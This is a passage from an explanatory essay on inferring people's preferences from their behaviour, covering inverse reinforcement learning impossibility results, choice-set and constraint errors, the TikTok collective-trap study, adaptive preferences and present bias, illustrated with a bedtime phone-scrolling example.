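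An anti-greedy person is implausible because they would choose badly in everything, even putting salt in their coffee. A person who lapses chooses badly only some of the time. A planner that is sensible at breakfast but goes wrong at eleven at night, combined with a reward that favours sleep, also fits the record. Many people would guess this explanation, but their guess comes from what they already believe about phones and bedtimes.

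### What a wrong guess costs

An assistant that cannot identify the reward might still hope to find a safe compromise. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limited that hope with a theorem about machines whose reward signal may be false. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the policy earns, both under the true reward. If the signal can be false in any way whatever, then for every policy

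worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy could suffer.

The proof pairs each possible reward function R, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with its opposite, 1 − R. A suitable corruption makes both produce the same signals, so the machine behaves the same way in both cases. Its returns under R and 1 − R add up to a constant, so any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result by treating the person's behaviour as the unreliable signal.

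Suppose the assistant arranges scrolling at bedtime on a share q of nights and sleep on the rest. If scrolling is worth 1 and sleep 0, it loses 1 − q a night on average, and if the values are reversed it loses q. The larger of these losses is at least a half. The assistant can get it down to a half only by tossing a coin every evening, which requires no observation of behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem about regret, which shows that every policy risks losing at least half of what is attainable when the set of possible rewards is wide enough.

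This is a worst case over all rewards, including absurd ones. An analyst who has any good reason to think a reward is more likely than its mirror image can do better on average. Everitt and colleagues supply such a reason for all their positive results by assuming that the signal is correct in certain known states and wrong in only a limited number of others.

### Why the simplest account does not help

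Simplicity seems like a good reason to prefer one explanation of behaviour over another. When several theories fit the same data, scientists choose the simplest, and "this person likes scrolling" seems simpler than "this person scrolls despite intending not to". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps.

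A program can compute the policy from any compatible pair of planner and reward by applying the planner to the reward. The instruction to do this is short, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that explains it.

Given the policy, only a few more lines of code are needed to produce the indifferent planner with its zero reward, or the greedy planner with its reward for doing whatever the person does. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant, c, more complex than the simplest pair.

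Reversing a reward is cheap as well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R),

and the reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour. The program needs two extra minus signs, however elaborate the original account of the person was. Suppose an analyst has somehow found the right pair, with a detailed model of how tiredness and habit distort a wish for sleep. Somewhere within c of it is a pair in which the person longs to stay up and has a planner that misfires in precisely the opposite way.

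Even a small difference in length can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a theory's probability. A ten-bit difference would favour the shorter version by about a thousand to one. But which version is shorter depends on the programming language. Maximisers are shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the largest item in a list, and minimisers are shorter in one with a command for finding the smallest. In most uses of the prior this matters little, because changing the language changes a theory's length by at most a fixed amount, which enough data will outweigh. Here all the candidates predict the same data, so more data cannot change the initial advantage.

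Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their argument fails in some languages, such as one designed to give the true pair the code "0" and every other pair an enormously long code. Their propositions hold only for what they call c-reasonable languages, in which the constructions above add at most c to the length, for some intuitively small c. They offer no independent test of reasonableness, and describe this as a long-standing open problem. Still, a language that gave the right answer about a person's wants would need to have that answer built in, so the answer would not come from simplicity alone.

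They also argue for, but do not prove, the stronger claim that any pair people would find reasonable is well above the minimum complexity. A reasonable pair has to specify how far the person falls short in each situation. Experiments on anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, suggest that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include such differences. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because in them the person errs either never or always. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and individuals, and a good argument can change one person's judgement. Thousands of years of effort have produced no simple method for inferring what people want from what they do.

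None of this quite establishes the claim, because a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If something like wants and a planning process really does generate what people do, the shortest program for the behaviour may run through both, and the degenerate pairs would then consist of that program plus a wrapper. Physics has the same formal structure, since one could write the entire history of the world into the initial conditions and add laws that do nothing, but physicists don't take this as a reason to stop looking for simple laws. The lack of a known recipe is weak evidence for Armstrong and Mindermann's claim.

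The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it is almost as simple as the right answer, even if the right answer is the simplest. A physicist can ignore the difference between two formulas that differ by cancelling minus signs, because they predict the same experimental results. But an assistant acts on R alone, and one of the two versions would lead it to keep the person awake.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex excludes the three standard cases, but still allows combinations of them, such as one that treats the person as a rule-follower on weekdays and a greedy maximiser at weekends.

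### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered a milder version of this problem decades earlier. Their models fix the planner as a rational maximiser but leave open the person's beliefs and how heavily they discount the future. Rawat and Rust cite papers from 1993 to 2002 showing that, without further restrictions, choices do not separately identify the reward function, the beliefs and the discount factor. In the bedtime problem, a complete record gives two numbers, the chance of scrolling when rested and the chance when tired. These depend on nine unknowns: a discount factor, four rewards (one for each action in each state), and four beliefs about the chance of being tired tomorrow.

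Suppose the analyst knows that β is 1 and that a tired day costs 2, and let q be how much more likely the person thinks a tired day is after scrolling than after sleep. The immediate advantage of scrolling is then

r = 2.2 + 2γq.

Scrolling is worth 4.0, as before, to someone with γ = 0.9 who is certain that it will tire them, 3.0 to an equally certain person with γ = 0.4, and 2.2 to someone who thinks it makes no difference. It is worth 0.4 to someone with γ = 0.9 who is convinced that early nights ruin the next day. All four people scroll on 90 nights in 100, and all four values are positive. Not knowing a person's beliefs or discounting leaves only the size of the preference uncertain here. If how bad a tired day is for the person is also unknown, or the person may not be a maximiser, the analyst can't infer the direction of the preference either.

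To get a single answer, economists add assumptions. The most common is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They may also fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. If the discount factor and beliefs are also fixed, these anchors determine all the other rewards, but a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model still fits the choices perfectly. Sometimes the assumptions are easy to accept. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 analysis of professional tennis, which Rust co-authored, that assumed winning the game was worth 1 to the server and losing it was worth 0. The analysis could then infer the players' beliefs about their chances from their serves, and it traced poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. There is no such obvious reward for using a phone at bedtime, and assuming rational expectations would rule out from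 the start a mistaken belief that the phone helps with falling asleep.

Some predictions about how people would behave in new circumstances can be made without full identification. But in 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who do not optimise, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from false beliefs.

### Writing the biases into the model

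One solution is to consider only planners that resemble people. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled two common human failings, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their model divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where a higher k means stronger discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth about $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. They therefore plan to wait for the $110, but take the $100 when day 30 comes. A naive person does not foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does and may take precautions. The algorithm calculates how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise is, given the person's actions.

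In their test case, one simulated person walking to a vegetarian café for lunch passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A simple preference for doughnuts or for the café explains neither walk well, and the algorithm uses that mismatch as evidence. From the first walk, it infers either that the person is very erratic or that they are naive and value the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

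In the result most relevant to the bedtime record, a person chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three and took the long way round to the café on the third. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. So the less frequent choice can be the better guide to what someone wants, provided that the route shows an effort to avoid the alternative, but a count of late nights doesn't record such efforts.

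Evans and colleagues had no true answer to compare the model's with, so they asked people. Of 50 participants who saw the same three walks, 27 thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but coin tosses would produce about the same result. In another experiment, 120 participants favoured explanations that involved temptation after seeing two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. Other participants, who did not see those earlier walks and were not assured that the walker knew which places were open, found false beliefs and plain preferences more plausible. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for future work.

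The method avoids the impossibility theorem by limiting which planners it considers. Its noise parameter cannot be negative, which rules out a person who does the opposite of what they want. That exclusion is easy to accept, but the method may also leave out the correct planner. Hyperbolic discounting has its own identification problems, which matter for doomscrolling.

### Learning the biases from data

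Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of how assuming a particular bias can mislead. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst whose only model of bias was hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once the network is trained, the algorithm holds it fixed and adjusts the reward until the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour.

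*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* cites the impossibility theorem and therefore makes two assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The second is either that the analyst knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and can learn the planner from those, or that the person is close to optimal. Under the near-optimal assumption, the method first trains a neural network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the behaviour.

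Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around random 14-by-14 grids. Some were optimal and others were short-sighted, time-inconsistent, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The team scored each inferred reward by how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would collect by following it.

| How the algorithm obtained its planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
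|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned, with no optimal starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the demonstrator's bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but much of its advantage over assuming optimality came from noisy demonstrators. With noise-free demonstrators, including most of the biased ones, assuming optimality did about as well as learning. Shah and colleagues suspect that this is because a biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square reveals where that square is. Using a neural network as the planner also reduced the reward recovered. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered between 86 and 89 per cent.

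The last row of the table illustrates the impossibility theorem. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had shifted, and the version that did not start from an optimal planner predicted best. For an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, against 64 per cent for the version that did start from one. Yet the reward function it inferred was almost useless, so the gap that Ghosal and colleagues found between fitting behaviour and knowing what someone wants remains even when a method predicts behaviour well in a new setting.

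Neither pair of assumptions transfers easily to bedtime. An analyst could learn someone's planner from how they catch trains, where the aim is obvious. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and someone who is punctual at the station may still stay up too late on their phone. Assuming near-optimality rules out a person who always does the opposite of what they want, but it also counts against the possibility that someone fails to do what they want on ninety nights in a hundred.

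### Assumptions that no observation supplies

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of a policy covers everything a person does, including speech. A planner can produce "I wish I had gone to bed" as readily as it produces scrolling. An analyst who counts the remark as evidence of a want must already assume that what people say is a more reliable guide to their wants than what they do. People's assessments of their own values also shift with details as small as the order of the questions.

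Observing a person's internal reasoning runs into a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house and deciding whether to call Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. These two rewards are exact opposites, but either could lead her to call. She could call because she wants the money and her cards make her expect to win, or because she wants to flatter Bob and his confident manner makes her expect to lose. A printout of her reasoning would settle the question only if the reader knew that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represented that, and the quantities in a brain have no labels.

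Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge each other's wants and failings all the time and often agree. They take this to show that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning premises about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and propose finding the smallest set that would let an algorithm infer the rest from data. One candidate for the bedtime case is that a plan made at breakfast has more authority than a choice made at eleven at night. The ninety nights count as lapses under that premise, but if the opposite is assumed, the breakfast plans are wishful talk. Who is entitled to choose between these premises is a separate dispute.

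## What does a choice reveal when the options are few, hidden or bad?

If a neighbour's music keeps the bedtime scroller awake, their ninety late nights reveal nothing about how they value sleep, because sleep wasn't an option and a choice shows only how someone ranks the options they had. The Boltzmann formula sums over every action open to the person, so the analyst has to decide which actions those were before inferring anything.

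### Options that were never there

Suppose the rewards for this person are 0 for lying awake, 2.2 for scrolling and 5 for falling asleep at eleven, with β = 1 and no effect on the next day. When they can't fall asleep, they can only scroll or lie awake, and they scroll on 90 per cent of nights. An analyst who mistakes the other 10 per cent for nights of sleep will infer that scrolling is worth 2.2 more than sleep, when sleep is actually worth 2.8 more than scrolling.

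With a better diary, which distinguishes lying awake from sleeping, the ratio of scrolling to lying awake gives the correct difference in value of 2.2. But if the analyst still believes that sleep was possible, a hundred nights without it would make them 95 per cent confident that sleep is worth at least 3.4 less than scrolling, and more nights would make sleep look worse still.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

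Freedman and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter by simulating people crossing four gridworlds that contained lava. Each simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own option set. The robot inferred a reward from that one route while assuming a different option set, then acted on the inferred reward. Regret here is the true reward the robot lost by not knowing the person's real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped. Each row below averages 24 cases, and "the best option" is the best in either set.

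| The robot's mistake about the options | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some that the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some that the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some that the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows show equal and opposite results, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would choose the same thing from either set, swapping the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Average regret is therefore zero whenever each mistake is as likely as its reverse. This offers limited reassurance, because an analyst makes one particular mistake, and someone listing the options from outside may be more inclined to add options than to forget them.

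In the last row, where regret reached 24.7 in the worst case, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person has only two routes, both of which cross a lot of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot's list includes that route alongside shorter ones with less lava, so the robot concludes that the person wants to spend as long as possible in lava. This happens when the person's best available option is the worst one on the robot's list. The first analyst of the sleepless person made the same mistake by adding sleep to the list and leaving out lying awake.

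Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options. If the list includes every option the person had, and they had at least two, their choice cannot rank last on it. The analyst with the better diary had such a list, and was right about lying awake but wrong about sleep. A long list limits the error but doesn't prevent it. These experiments used one demonstration each, so they don't show how the error grows when the same constrained choice is repeated every night.

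### Inferring what a person could not do

An analyst can also try to infer the limits on a person's options from their behaviour. This is the aim of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, review. The algorithm usually starts from a known reward function and calculates the best behaviour under it. Where that behaviour goes somewhere the person never went, the algorithm marks the place as off limits, and it repeats the process until the two behaviours match. In the maximum-entropy version for predictable environments, a course of action τ that respects the constraints C has probability

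P(τ | C) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(C),

where r(τ) is its total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(r) over all courses of action that C allows. Ruling out an attractive course that the person never took makes Z(C) smaller, and so makes everything they did do more probable.

If the analyst knows that the three bedtime activities are worth 0, 2.2 and 5, and sleep is worth 5, the model predicts sleep on 94 per cent of nights. A hundred nights without sleep would have a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰, so the analyst can safely conclude that something prevented it. Forbidding everything the person didn't do would also fit the record, so algorithms that infer constraints look for the smallest set that explains it. Several different constraints may still fit equally well.

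The conclusion depends on knowing that the person wanted to sleep. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still defines the task with a known reward, but the reward is in doubt when the aim is to learn someone's preferences. Without a known reward, the data can look the same whether a person avoids an action because it is forbidden or because they dislike it.

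Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who always takes a route worth 9, although a shorter route through a certain spot is worth 10. The spot may be closed to the traveller, or they may dislike it by, say, 1.5. Both explanations fit every journey. But if the value of the longer route falls to 8, a traveller who merely dislikes the spot will go through it, because 10 − 1.5 is more than 8, while one who can't enter will still take the longer route.

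Changing the incentive can therefore show that an option was available, but not that it was unavailable. If the bedtime scroller starts falling asleep at eleven when somebody offers $50 a night, sleep was possible. If they don't, sleep may be impossible, or $50 may be too little.

Many constraints limit an action without forbidding it, and these can hide how strongly a person wants to take it. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) consider two actions, the second worth 2 more than the first. A person who follows the maximum-entropy model would take the second 88 per cent of the time, but a rule caps this at 75 per cent, so they take it exactly 75 per cent of the time. An analyst who ignores the cap infers that the difference in worth is ln 3, or about 1.1. An analyst who knows about the cap can infer only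 that the difference is at least 1.1.

The same reasoning applies to the bedtime record if the neighbour is quiet on only ten nights in a hundred and the person sleeps on all ten. The advantage of scrolling over sleep could then be 2.2 or any lower number, including a negative one. Knowing about the constraint keeps us from treating 2.2 as exact, but we still can't tell which option the person prefers.

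Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this loss of information can occur whenever a person has reached a limit. They also show that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to other constraints and slightly different transition probabilities only if the analyst has recovered it up to a constant. This is impossible in any problem with more than one state if the reward function is unrestricted. It becomes possible if the reward depends on a few known features and no combination of them can reproduce the effect of the constraint or of potential shaping. A feature that records only whether the person slept on a noisy night would not meet this condition, but one that also covers sleep on holiday, away from the music, might.

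Evidence can also come from other people who face the same limits but want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated ten journeys by a traveller who likes grass and ten by one who likes rocks, across a grid with impassable water. Their algorithm received the journeys unlabelled, sorted them by preference and correctly marked the water as forbidden, since neither traveller had entered it. It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had gone there. A dislike shared by both travellers would produce much the same journeys as a ban, so comparing people works best when their tastes differ.

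Constraints do much less harm to the inference of preferences when the analyst can observe them. Rawat and Rust describe work by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. These taxes limited what people could afford, but they were publicly known, so the team could account for them when inferring drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and traded. The team then predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce pollution.

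### Facts that the person had and the analyst lacks

An analyst who lists the options correctly may still misread a choice because the person making it knew more about them than the analyst does. Benac and colleagues imagine doctors who correctly give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using standard inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time.

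A diary that omits the neighbour's music is misleading in the same way. The ten early nights look like random exceptions to a preference for scrolling, but the person slept every time the music stopped.

Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the reward that would make such decisions look optimal. They first apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to the recorded data and hold the resulting reward fixed. They then add a separate correction to it for each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, and penalise large corrections. They use the average size of the remaining corrections to measure what may be missing.

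The measure gave the expected results in simulated navigation tasks, where the team knew what information they had hidden. It was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one decision, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two decisions, and 2.7 when two independent facts did. In a simulator of chemotherapy decisions, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as the team removed more of the patient's data.

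They then used real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians had given fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. With time and 14 clinical variables available, the standard method matched 63 per cent of their decisions. Adding the corrections raised this to 89 per cent, and the average correction was 5.6. When the team hid everything except the time, the standard method matched 55 per cent and the average correction rose to 13.7. Restoring only variables that predict treatment poorly left the average at 13.6, so the size of the corrections depends on how relevant the available variables are rather than how many there are.

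Part of the improvement from 63 to 89 per cent follows from the method's design, because it fits a correction to each stay, and large enough corrections could reproduce any sequence of treatments. The result also does not establish that the clinicians were right. Benac and colleagues assume that they were close to optimal, and say that someone who trusted the dataset more than the doctors could reasonably prefer the opposite explanation. The method estimates how much relevant information the records would have to lack for the doctors to have been close to optimal.

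### When other people's choices remove the option

Other people can also take an option away. A student may want to live on a campus where nobody uses TikTok, but can only choose whether to quit while everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (*American Economic Review*), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between students' preference for a campus without TikTok and their preference for quitting by themselves. The full design is in a manuscript of the same title (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024).

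The usual way to value a free app is to ask how much someone would need to be paid to give it up. This compares using the app with not using it while everyone else carries on. Let u(1, X) be a person's benefit from using an app that a share X of other people use, and u(0, X) their benefit from not using it. The individual surplus of a user is

u(1, X) − u(0, X).

The product market surplus instead compares using the app with a world in which nobody does, u(0, 0). If that world counts as zero, the two are related by

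individual surplus = product market surplus − u(0, X).

When being left out hurts, u(0, X), the utility of not using the app, is negative, so the individual surplus overstates the app's value. Staying is perfectly rational, but the outside option has got worse.

The researchers asked American college students for three valuations, each covering four weeks. The first was the payment they would need to deactivate their account while others kept theirs. The second was the payment they would need if all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. For the third, they chose whether all participating students, including themselves, should deactivate, and then said how much they would pay or need to be paid for that to happen. A series of offers narrowed each answer to a $20 range. The researchers tied the payments to a random draw, so students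 had no reason to misstate their price. In the table, a positive number is the average payment users required, and a negative number is the average amount they would pay.

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| The student, after the researchers ask the others too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| All participating students | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

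About 90 per cent of users wanted to be paid to quit alone, yet 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for everyone to quit. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief that repeats the main social media figures, reports that the average amount people would pay for a general shutdown rises to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram when non-users are included.

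The TikTok averages have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Compared with nobody using the app, a student gains $39 from using it when most others have stopped, loses $24 when everyone uses it, and, by the formula above, loses $79 when they are the only one without it. Each student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, but students as a group would be better off if nobody used it. An agreement to quit would be hard to sustain because each student would want to go back.

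The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The Instagram average of −$6 has a standard error of about $7, so the true average could easily be zero, and the median user valued the platform's existence at $10.

The maps column is a control, since people who don't use navigation apps such as Google Maps should not feel left out. The apps' average value stayed positive, and only 5 per cent of respondents said they would rather live in a world without them, compared with 57 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram. The questions are therefore unlikely to have pushed everyone towards a negative answer.

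But the value of maps also fell by $32 between the first and third valuations, compared with $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike large technology companies, digital products in general or other people's phone use. If the same motives account for $32 of the fall for each social platform, the remaining effect of being left out would be too small to make either average negative. That adjustment is crude, and disliking TikTok's owner is still a reason to want TikTok gone. But it does mean that fear of missing out can't explain the whole gap, although 76 per cent of Instagram users who wanted a world without it gave that as a reason for staying. Among the equivalent TikTok users, 40 per cent gave that reason and a third cited addiction, which is a problem of self-control rather than of limited options.

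The sample is also limited. The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 maps users, all students and about seven in ten of them women. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed.

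The researchers told students that a mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up. No university reached that threshold, so no mass deactivation took place, and the researchers concede that what they told students came close to deception. Students put the chance of a deactivation at 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platforms' existence any more highly.

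The right outside option depends on how the answer will be used. An assistant deciding whether to delete one student's account should use the $55 figure, which implies that deletion would be a mistake. But the same figure has the wrong sign as a measure of whether TikTok is good for its users. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to a record of app use would recover only the first comparison, because no student in the record ever had the second choice.

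### When the want itself adapts

The students could put a price on an option they didn't have because they still wanted it. Lasting scarcity may also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrates what he calls adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's taste changes because the grapes are out of reach, through a process that the fox neither chooses nor notices. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what one can have, which many people would call wisdom. It also differs from having a false belief about what is possible, which may leave the want intact.

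All the methods above treat the reward function as fixed while the options vary, so even the test of restoring the missing option fails if the person's preferences have adapted to its absence. Suppose that after years of noise the person cares much less about early nights, and the value of sleep has fallen from 5 to 1. When the neighbour moves out, the person will still scroll on about 71 per cent of nights, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the music had never affected the person's choices.

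The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise measures of welfare based on satisfaction or desire, because people in long deprivation may learn to expect little. His *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. A survey can't show whether the widows had stopped wanting better health or had only stopped complaining, but their answers would be misleading in either case.

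Martha Nussbaum concluded in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that preferences formed under injustice can't be the standard for judging that injustice. She proposed a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that every society should secure. Unlike behaviour alone, the list provides a view of what is good for people that doesn't depend on what they currently choose. It also lets an outsider tell someone that their preferences are defective.

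Critics object that discounting preferences adapted to hardship is disrespectful to people who choose well under it. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may want to eat as much as he does, but correctly judge that a quarrel would be worse for her than a smaller meal. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan described veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi who disliked some parts of the practice, valued others, and understood the consequences of refusing. She saw them as bargaining within tight limits, and objected to portraying them as dupes. Elizabeth Barnes similarly argued in 2009 that if adapting to a limitation were enough to discredit a preference, nobody would have to believe disabled people who say that their lives go well.

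Serene Khader accepts much of this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She reserves the label for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that we would expect the person to give up in better ones. In her view, people with such preferences can still reason and choose for themselves, and outsiders should work out with them what needs to change. Her last condition is a prediction that evidence can count against, but that evidence has to come from after conditions have improved, perhaps years after, so a record made during the hardship can't test it.

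The objection is most convincing where the supposedly adapted preference is really a sensible choice among bad options. The woman who eats less doesn't need different preferences, and an analyst who recorded how a quarrel would harm her would have no reason to think she did.

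## Does doomscrolling show what people want?

Someone who lies in bed reading about wars and disasters until one in the morning usually has better options, and often says the next day that they should have taken one. *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults* (Li and Yin, 2026) defines doomscrolling as returning repeatedly to mostly negative or threatening material online and finding it hard to stop, even though it is unpleasant. This is narrower than heavy use, so a person who watches cooking videos for four hours isn't doomscrolling, and neither is one who reads grim news for twenty minutes and then puts the phone down. Researchers also distinguish it from problematic social media use, which involves a loss of control over any kind of content.

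Saying that someone finds it hard to stop scrolling implies that they want to stop, and a log of screen time can't show that. A woman whose parents live in a city under bombardment may read the news until one in the morning because she wants to know what is happening. Her log looks the same as that of someone who meant to stop at half past eleven but kept reading. An analyst who labels both of them doomscrollers has assumed that both wanted to stop, when the inference was supposed to find out what they wanted.

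Evidence that doomscrollers feel worse doesn't settle whether they want to doomscroll either. Li and Yin pooled correlations from 21 studies and found that people who doomscroll more also report more anxiety and depression (both 0.35), more psychological distress (0.51) and less satisfaction with life (−0.25). They rate the certainty of all these figures as very low. Most of the studies were cross-sectional, so the correlations may arise because anxious people look for more bad news. And the woman with parents in the city would still choose to read the news even though it distressed her.

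The better-designed experiments have mostly studied social media use as a whole, or how platforms rank posts. Their findings apply to doomscrolling to the extent that it also happens because people abandon their plans in the moment and because feeds are tuned to keep them reading.

### A plan that reverses itself

Present bias, the extra weight people put on what comes now, is the usual explanation for someone who means to stop and doesn't. Its standard mathematical form is hyperbolic discounting, which earlier led a simulated walker into a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian lunch. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate it with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30, while going home at any point is worth 0. The person divides a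 reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the exercise comes immediately, and the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so they go home. They have learned nothing new about gyms in between. Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal, because each step that passes multiplies the value of everything still to come by the same factor. It is the only form of discounting with this property.

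What the person does next depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, because they stick to the original plan. A naive person buys it, intending to exercise, but goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees skipping the exercise, so they don't buy it. At bedtime, the resolute person is asleep by half past eleven, the naive one takes the phone to bed, planning to use it for five minutes, and the sophisticated one leaves it in the kitchen. All three can have the same rewards and discounting. Skalse and Abate leave open which type most resembles real people.

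The analyst who assumed the wrong discount factor for the bedtime scroller concluded that they liked the phone twice as much as they really did. Skalse and Abate's new result is that an analyst who knows exactly how a person discounts may still be unable to work out what they want. This is true even if the analyst knows that the gym-goer is naive, knows the discounting formula and β, and has unlimited data. A second person might get a reward of 1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising, and nothing afterwards. For both people, buying looks better than going home by 1, and exercising, when the time comes, looks worse by 1, so they make every choice with the same probability. But if we discount the future at a steady rate, with γ = 0.9, the gym-goer's plan is worth 8.9 and they ought to exercise, while the second person does best to buy the membership and go home. A helpful assistant would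 treat the two differently, but it cannot tell from their choices which one it is helping.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal situation. Their result applies to any task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps and in which some action affects the chance of reaching some later state. For every reward function in such a task, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when γ gives the next step exactly the weight the person gives it, which is a half in the gym example. Even with that γ, such pairs of reward functions exist in some tasks if the person's discounting is not exponential over the whole task. The result covers resolute, naive and sophisticated people.

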